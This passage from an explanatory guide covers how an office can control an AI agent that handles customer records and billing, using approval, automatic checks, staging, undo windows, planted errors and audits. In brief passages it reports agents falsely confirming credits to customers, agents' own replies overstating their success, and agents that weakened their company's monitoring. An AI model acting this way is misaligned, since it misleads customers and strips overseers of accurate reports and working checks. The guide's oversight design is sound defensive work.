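These figures are weaker evidence about silent errors than they appear. Of the 2,921 runs labelled anomalous, 1,245 contained an explicit error, which ordinary monitoring could have found. The labelling rule also treated any run that used the same tool twice as an anomaly. It would therefore label a run anomalous if an agent called one tool 400 times to edit payment terms, whether the terms were right or wrong.

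False alarms would also be more of a problem in practice. More than 60% of the runs in this data were anomalies. The published scores imply that the classifier trained on normal runs wrongly flagged about 9 of 271 normal ones, or 3.3%. Suppose 20 of an office's 1,000 runs go wrong. At the same rates, the office would get about 19 genuine alarms and 33 false ones. That may be acceptable if each takes a minute to dismiss, but people who mostly see false alarms are likely to become careless, as they do with approval requests.

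### Holding changes back

Any check is more useful if it runs before the change takes effect. Staging means keeping a change in a temporary place until the checks have finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to whole tasks. Its program makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy, puts outgoing messages in an outbox, and tracks which results came from which data. At the end of the task, it examines everything together and either releases it all or discards it.

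The reason for waiting is that a harmful task can consist of harmless steps. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. They ran 45 workflows with violations of this sort. Without protection, the violations took effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45.

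Staging allows time in which a mistake is very easy to fix, but it doesn't find errors by itself. Cordon checks where information came from and whether the agent had authority to use it, so a wrong payment term from an authorised agent would presumably pass. The office could have the agent write its 400 terms to a draft table and copy them into the live records only after the contract check. If the records had to change at once, the office could hold the invoices overnight instead. This works better for actions that can wait a day, such as sending an invoice, than for urgent ones, such as sending a password-reset email.

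### Keeping an undo window

When a change has to go live immediately, an office can keep an undo window, a period during which it can still restore the old state. The window has to be longer than the detection delay, so 30 days is plenty for the payment terms if a check runs every night, but too short if nobody checks them until next year's audit.

Someone has to prepare the undo before the action runs. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, each tool first saves what a reversal would need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the structure and the rows. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no reversal, so the system labels them unrecoverable and makes them wait for other agents to finish. The system deletes the saved copies once an agent's session commits, so it can use them to resolve conflicts between agents but not to reverse an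 error that someone finds a week later.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in LLM agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

An undo window also needs somebody to use it properly. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents could do this. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone-support, banking and app tasks, and restored each system to the moment just after the error. In one case, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message. Twelve models then took over from these points with different amounts of help.

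To recover completely, the agent had to fix the error, leave protected data intact, and finish the original task. When a customer was involved, it also had to follow company policy, meet the customer's request, make no false claims, and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | All models: error fixed | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error fixed | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
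|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Told that an error occurred | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

For most models, making the error loud changed nothing, so an alarm should go to a person or include repair steps that someone has already tested. GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, attempted 75 of the 129 errors, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

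The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of these errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't establish either for the other 57. Even where a fix existed, the best model with a repair plan completed only 54% of recoveries.

They also went through 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the wrong action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. Errors like the nine could only be prevented, because no undo window in the existing system would have helped, whatever its length.

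Repairs don't always last, either. In one group of tasks, 84 runs with a repair plan fixed the error at some point, but 13 of them later undid the fix. In another group, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's success test left the original error in place, and some of those errors were duplicate payments. An office that lets an agent repair its own mistakes should rerun the original check at the end and test for the specific error as well as for task success.

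### Where automatic checks fail

Some tasks have no independent standard of correctness. A manager who asks for last month's revenue may mean revenue before or after refunds, and checking the final number can't reveal which. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a test of 400 business questions, about half of which had no correct database query. For those questions, the right response was to ask what the user meant, decline, or say that the question couldn't be answered from the data. Lee's agent checked its results by fixed rules, such as whether the query covered the requested period. In the final test, all 24 of its answers to answerable questions were right, but it also answered 13 questions when it should have asked for clarification or declined.

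Even specifications that look precise can be ambiguous. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the text for one bracket could mean a depth of 40 or 48 millimetres. The automatic grader used one reading and a mechanical engineer used the other. Excluding that task lowers the silent failures to 16, 2 and 0 out of 144, but the benefit of measuring first remains.

A strict check will also reject good work. Leaving the bracket aside, the engineer disagreed with 3 of the 18 silent failures the grader had counted. A lenient check will let bad work through. Lee's rules rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of 86 answers that passed them in development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later round. An office that stops asking for approval because it has a check needs to know both error rates, and it will again need planted errors to measure how often bad work passes.

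Checks can fail silently too, like the ones in Wu's system that ran empty commands and passed. Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the rules of their own grader, regraded 519 attempts and found 17 silent failures that the earlier version had passed. For example, it had accepted a plate whose holes went only 5 millimetres into 8 millimetres of material, because it hadn't measured their depth.

One precaution is to treat a missing result as a failure, as EffectMatch does. If the nightly contract check has produced no result by morning, the invoices should stay where they are. Another is to prevent the agent from tampering with the check. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's own monitoring.

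Finally, a disclosure can't be undone. If an agent shares a folder of salary data with anyone who has the link, an hourly scan of permissions could find the mistake, and the office could restore the old setting in seconds. That would stop new readers, and an access log might show who had already looked, but those people would still know what their colleagues earn. Preventing that requires a check or approval before the agent shares the folder.

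## Sorting one agent's actions, step by step

With approval, automatic checks, staging and undo windows all available, an office still has to decide which control suits which action. Suppose the office sells software subscriptions to other businesses, and its agent now handles all customer records and billing. The office can sort the agent's actions in seven steps:

1. List the actions the agent can take.
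2. Name the most likely wrong version of each action.
3. Record the immediate loss, the harm per day and the undo window.
4. Write down who would notice the error, by what signal, and when.
5. Estimate the reviewer's catch rate with planted errors.
6. Choose a treatment.
7. Audit the results and revise the choice.

The procedure resembles failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Like the generic version in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), it starts with a list of functions and ends with remedies. But it uses dollars and days instead of scores, and it tests the reviewer as well as the agent.

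### What is likely to go wrong

The list in step 1 should be organized by effect rather than by tool. One tool for updating records might change a single address, overwrite a field in 400 records or merge two customers' records, and these actions need different controls.

The most likely error is usually more mundane than the worst one. Liu and colleagues found that their strongest system typically failed by confusing records with similar names or setting a search filter slightly too wide or too narrow. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026) lists cancelling the wrong order, modifying the wrong item and using an ineligible refund method. In a support-desk task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. No connected tool can issue a credit, so an agent that confirms one has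 misled the customer.

The most likely error is often a failure to act. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), missed actions made up 70.3% of a customer-service agent's failures, and correct actions with wrong details made up 20.4%. Often the agent looked up the records, met a complication such as a limit on payment methods, then stopped or passed the customer to human staff. Approval can't catch a missed action because the agent submits nothing to approve. The office therefore also needs a daily list of customer requests that the agent closed without changing anything.

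For the undo window, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording whether each action's effects are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, and judging this by the action's consequences rather than the command. Cancelling a tool call, for example, doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. The payment company's documentation may show which category applies. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, deletion is permanent, immediately cancels active subscriptions and removes all card details. Staff can cancel some card refunds, but only for a short period, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, so the agent can't pay a stranger by mistyping an account number, but it could still refund the wrong customer's payment.

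The agent's own report shouldn't count as a signal in step 4. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested sixteen agent systems on 555 tasks involving customer records in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, and the systems fully succeeded on 64% to 84% of them. For the four systems they examined most closely, judging only the agent's replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. In one trial, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply, actions and order of work all passed inspection, and only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, revealed the duplicate.

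The office's answers to the first four steps might look like this, with invented figures:

| Action | Times a day | Most likely error | Immediate loss | Harm per day | Undo window | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records | 1,500 | Opens a similarly named customer | $0 | $0 | Not needed | Nobody |
| Drafting a reply for staff to send | 20 | Promises a refund that policy forbids | $0 | $0 | Until someone sends it | The employee who reads it, the same day |
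| Sending an email | 180 | Confirms a credit that nobody issued | $20 | $0 | None | The customer, from the next invoice, in about 30 days |
| Changing one address | 40 | Changes a similarly named customer's address | $0 | $5 | Until the next invoice goes out | That customer, when no invoice arrives, in about 30 days |
| Bulk-editing a field | 1 | Puts wrong values in hundreds of records | $0 | $100 | Until invoices use the values | An auditor, perhaps in a year |
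| Merging duplicate customers | 10 | Combines two different customers | $0 | $30 | About a week, until new orders mix | One of the customers, from an invoice, in about 30 days |
| Issuing a refund | 50 | Refunds the wrong item or amount | $95 on average, $900 at most | $0 | Short, and only for some cards | The customer, within days, if it is too small; probably nobody if it is too large |
| Deleting an account | 2 | Deletes a similarly named customer | $8,000 | $0 | None | The customer, within hours, when the service stops |

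When a rare error is far worse than the likely one, the office should record both. For example, an email could disclose another customer's payment history, which might cost $5,000.

A wrong search does no direct harm, but the agent could disclose what it finds. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone agents, points out that the final state of a database can't show whether an agent disclosed protected information. The office should therefore limit each search to the customer who made the request and check what the agent puts in its emails.

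### Measuring the reviewer

The office could assume a catch rate, but if the assumption were wrong, it would misjudge how many cases need human review. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases an agent would have to hand to human reviewers to reach a target level of reliability. When the reviewers' assumed success rate fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 arrangements in the study sent every case to a person.

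An organisation can instead plant errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends slipping invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval queue while reviewers handle their normal workload. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

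The planted errors should resemble the likely ones from step 2. For merges, these are pairs of different businesses with similar names and nearby addresses, which the office will probably have to invent. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) notes that real customer databases lack verified labels for duplicates, so the study generated its own test records, with typing errors, nicknames, altered company suffixes and changed telephone numbers. The system must also block a planted merge if the reviewer accepts it.

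Suppose reviewers see 20 planted bad merges over two weeks and stop 14, a catch rate of 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If 3% of real merges are wrong and each wrong one costs $30 a day for 30 days, the cost rule gives the loss that one review prevents on average:

0.03 × 0.70 × $900 = $18.90

A careful review takes six minutes and costs $6 at $60 an hour. Even a catch rate of 48% would prevent about $13 in losses, so the office doesn't need a more precise estimate to decide that merges are worth reviewing. It should allow for the estimated catch rate being somewhat too high, though, because two planted errors a day make bad merges much more common than usual and may keep reviewers unusually alert.

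### Choosing a treatment

The office can choose among five treatments:

- **Run freely:** the agent acts at once, and the office keeps a log.
- **Run with an automatic check:** a program compares the action with an independent record and stops it if they don't match.
- **Hold for batch review:** the agent puts its changes in a staging area and continues working, and a person reviews them together at a set time.
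- **Require approval:** the agent waits for a person to decide on the individual action.
- **Forbid:** the agent doesn't have the permission, and a person does the work.

Four questions, asked in this order, lead to a treatment:

1. Would an error cause a large, permanent loss, and could a person or a safer action replace this one at little cost? If so, forbid it.
2. Would an error be harmless unless a later action used it, and does that later action have its own control? If so, let it run freely.
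3. Can a program compare the action with a record that the agent didn't write? If so, use an automatic check.
4. Can the action wait until the end of the day? If so, hold it for batch review. Otherwise, require approval.

Either form of review has to pass the cost rule at the measured catch rate. If it doesn't, the office needs to improve what the reviewer sees or restrict what the agent can do.

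For comparison, suppose a severity-only rule requires approval whenever an error could plausibly cost $500 or more at once, and a detectability-only rule requires it whenever an error could go unnoticed for more than two days. Each rule lets all other actions run without approval.

| Action | Severity only | Detectability only | The office's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Run | Approve | Run freely |
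| Drafting a reply | Run | Run | Run freely |
| Sending an email | Approve | Approve | Run with an automatic check |
| Changing one address | Run | Approve | Run with an automatic check |
| Bulk-editing a field | Run | Approve | Hold for batch review |
| Merging duplicate customers | Run | Approve | Hold for batch review |
| Issuing a refund | Approve | Approve | Require approval for larger refunds, with an automatic check for the rest |
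| Deleting an account | Approve | Run | Forbid |

The severity rule would generate 232 approval requests a day and the detectability rule 1,781. The two rules give different results for five of the eight actions.

The detectability rule is wrong for searches. Nobody would notice a bad search, but it does no harm until the agent uses the result in an email or an edit, and those have their own controls. Requiring approval for searches would add 1,500 reviews a day and prevent almost no harm.

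For address changes, the severity rule overlooks harm that accumulates. A wrong address costs nothing on the first day and $150 after 30 days. An automated check is a better remedy than approval, because a program can compare the new address and the account number with the customer's message. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* describes a guard that blocks an action if it conflicts with the records the agent has retrieved. That wouldn't help if the agent had opened the wrong customer's file, since the action would be consistent with those records. The check should start from the sender's account, and the system should also email a notice to the customer whose record changed, who would then probably notice a mistake within a day.

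The severity rule also lets bulk edits and merges run, and one published scheme nearly does too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. It rates updates to customer records "reversible", messages to customers "hard to reverse", and moving funds "irreversible". A merge would presumably count as an update, but to undo one after a few weeks of new orders, someone would have to work out which customer placed each order.

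The detectability rule correctly requires a person to review both actions first. The office could check a payment term against contracts, but not a customer's sales region, and it has no list of true duplicates to check merges against. Neither action is urgent, so the agent can hold them for review at the end of the day. For a bulk edit, the reviewer compares ten randomly chosen records with their source. This has an 89% chance of revealing at least one error if the agent got one record in five wrong, but only an 18% chance if it got one in fifty wrong, so batch review mainly protects against errors with a shared cause.

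The detectability rule fails badly for deletions. A customer whose account is wrongly deleted will complain within hours, but the complaint won't restore it. The severity rule requires approval, which is better but still too weak, because reviewers who miss 30% of bad merges would probably also miss some deletions of the wrong customer when names are similar. The agent can instead suspend the account, which staff can easily reverse, and an employee can delete it 30 days later. At two deletions a day, this adds very little work.

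Both rules require approval for all 180 emails, because neither makes an exception for actions a program could review. A program can check that the recipient belongs to the right account, that any attachment concerns the same customer, and that the billing system contains every credit or refund the email mentions. Both rules also require approval for every refund. A program can check a refund's amount and order but not whether the customer's complaint is justified, and the customer is usually waiting for an answer, so a person should approve refunds one at a time if the office has enough reviewers.

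### Fitting the approvals into 40 reviews a day

The office has one person who can spend four hours a day on reviews, enough for 40 careful ones. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, then tracking how long requests wait, how long each review takes and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the catch rate drops at 40 reviews a day, the limit is too high.

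| Use of the reviewer's time | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50 | 12 |
| Merges | 10 | 10 |
| One bulk edit, which takes as long as four reviews | 4 | 4 |
| Actions that failed an automatic check | 5 | 6 |
| Planted errors | 2 | 2 |
| Random audits | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 76 | 39 |

The first plan needs nearly twice the available time, and refunds are the obvious place to cut. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an item is to be wrong, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and how much effort the review takes. In the paper's own test, with enough time to review 20% of items, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers and did better on another. The advantage depended on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer could correct.

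Suppose 4% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and a wrong refund loses its full amount. Twelve refunds a day exceed $100 and average $300, so reviewing one prevents an average of $9.60 in losses, more than the $6 the review costs. The other 38 average $30, and reviewing one prevents only 96 cents in losses. The office would leave those to the automatic check even if it had reviewers to spare.

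The $100 limit should apply to the total a customer receives in a month, not to each refund. Otherwise the agent could give one customer five $90 credits without review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying approval to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses, so a credit or a free upgrade counts like a refund.

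The revised plan leaves room for one more review. On busy days, Reid and colleagues would slow the agent down, pause less important work or add reviewers. Merges can wait until the next morning. If the reviewer works faster instead, the catch rate used in these calculations will no longer apply.

### Auditing what nobody reviews

Most emails, address changes and small refunds now take effect without a person seeing them. Suppose an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen address changes with the customers' original requests and finds no errors. If the true error rate is π, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − π)³⁰⁰. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains how to find the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval by setting that chance equal to 5%:

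(1 − π)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which matches the 3/n shortcut. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. At 10,000 changes a year, even a 1% error rate would mean around 100 wrong addresses.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, gives the same warning about drug trials that report no side effects, and advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If the auditor recognises only 60% of wrong addresses, 300 clean checks put the true error rate below about 1.7%, and the office would need 500 to put it below 1%. If the auditor compares each address with the agent's summary of the request instead of the request itself, a misreading will look correct however many addresses the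 auditor checks.

The sample also has to come from a single kind of action. If the auditor drew 300 actions at random from the agent's whole log, about 250 would be searches and only one or two would be merges. A clean result would then provide almost no evidence about merges.

At five audits a day, 300 checks take 60 working days, and the office may have changed the agent's model by then. But it may not need a limit as low as 1%. A wrong address costs $150, and a review costs $6 and catches 70% of errors, so approval would save money only if more than 5.7% of changes were wrong. About 50 checks with no errors are enough to rule out a rate that high, and they take two weeks. The ICO advises organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the acceptable error rate in their test plan. If the office settles these before the audit begins, nobody can relax the standard after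 seeing the results.

### Signs that the classification is failing

Small changes can add up to a large error without any of them triggering a review. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models it tested had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through occasional but severe errors that built up. Newer models may do better, but an office won't see errors build up if it compares each version of a record only with the previous one. It should also compare a sample of records with copies from several months earlier. A cluster of actions just below a limit also deserves attention, such as a series of 45-record edits to the same field when edits to more than 50 records go to batch review.

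An approval can also become outdated before the action takes effect. Suppose a reviewer approves a $200 refund at three o'clock using order details from one o'clock, but a colleague already refunded the order by phone at two. Yuxiang Peng and Xiaodi Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this a stale approval. In a related test without human reviewers, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. Checks based on the budget at the time of each request let about 80 through. When the system checked and committed each transfer as a single protected step, exactly 50 went through.

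The system should therefore recheck a refund at the moment of payment, but not every change should cancel the approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, recommend rechecking the facts that justified the action. For a refund, these include whether the order is still unrefunded and whether the customer's monthly total has changed, but not whether the customer's telephone number has. A failed recheck can still waste the reviewer's work. When other transfers could use up the same budget during a review, Peng and Xiaodi Wu found that every waiting approval became invalid unless the system had reserved the money or blocked competing transfers. The office can similarly mark an order "refund pending" while the reviewer decides. If many approved refunds fail the final recheck, reviews are taking too long or the system isn't reserving the orders.

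A lapsed monitor is harder to spot because it looks like a period without errors. In eight weeks, Wu counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal failed to reach a person in a usable form. The office expects its automatic checks to stop about six actions a day. If these stops occur at random, a day with none should come only about once in 400, so one such day is reason enough to investigate. The office can also submit a wrong address to the check every morning and confirm that the alert reaches the employee responsible. If the alert doesn't arrive, the agent should queue its address changes until the check works again, because the decision to let them run depended on that check.

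Complaints are a poor substitute for a monitor. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

If all the complaints concern errors in the same direction, errors in the other direction may be going unreported. Suppose the agent issues 3,100 refunds in a quarter, and customers complain that 12 were too small but never that one was too large. Based on complaints alone, the error rate is about 0.4%. If a random audit of 200 refunds finds four errors, the rate is closer to 2%, or about 62 wrong refunds, and customers have reported only about a fifth of them.
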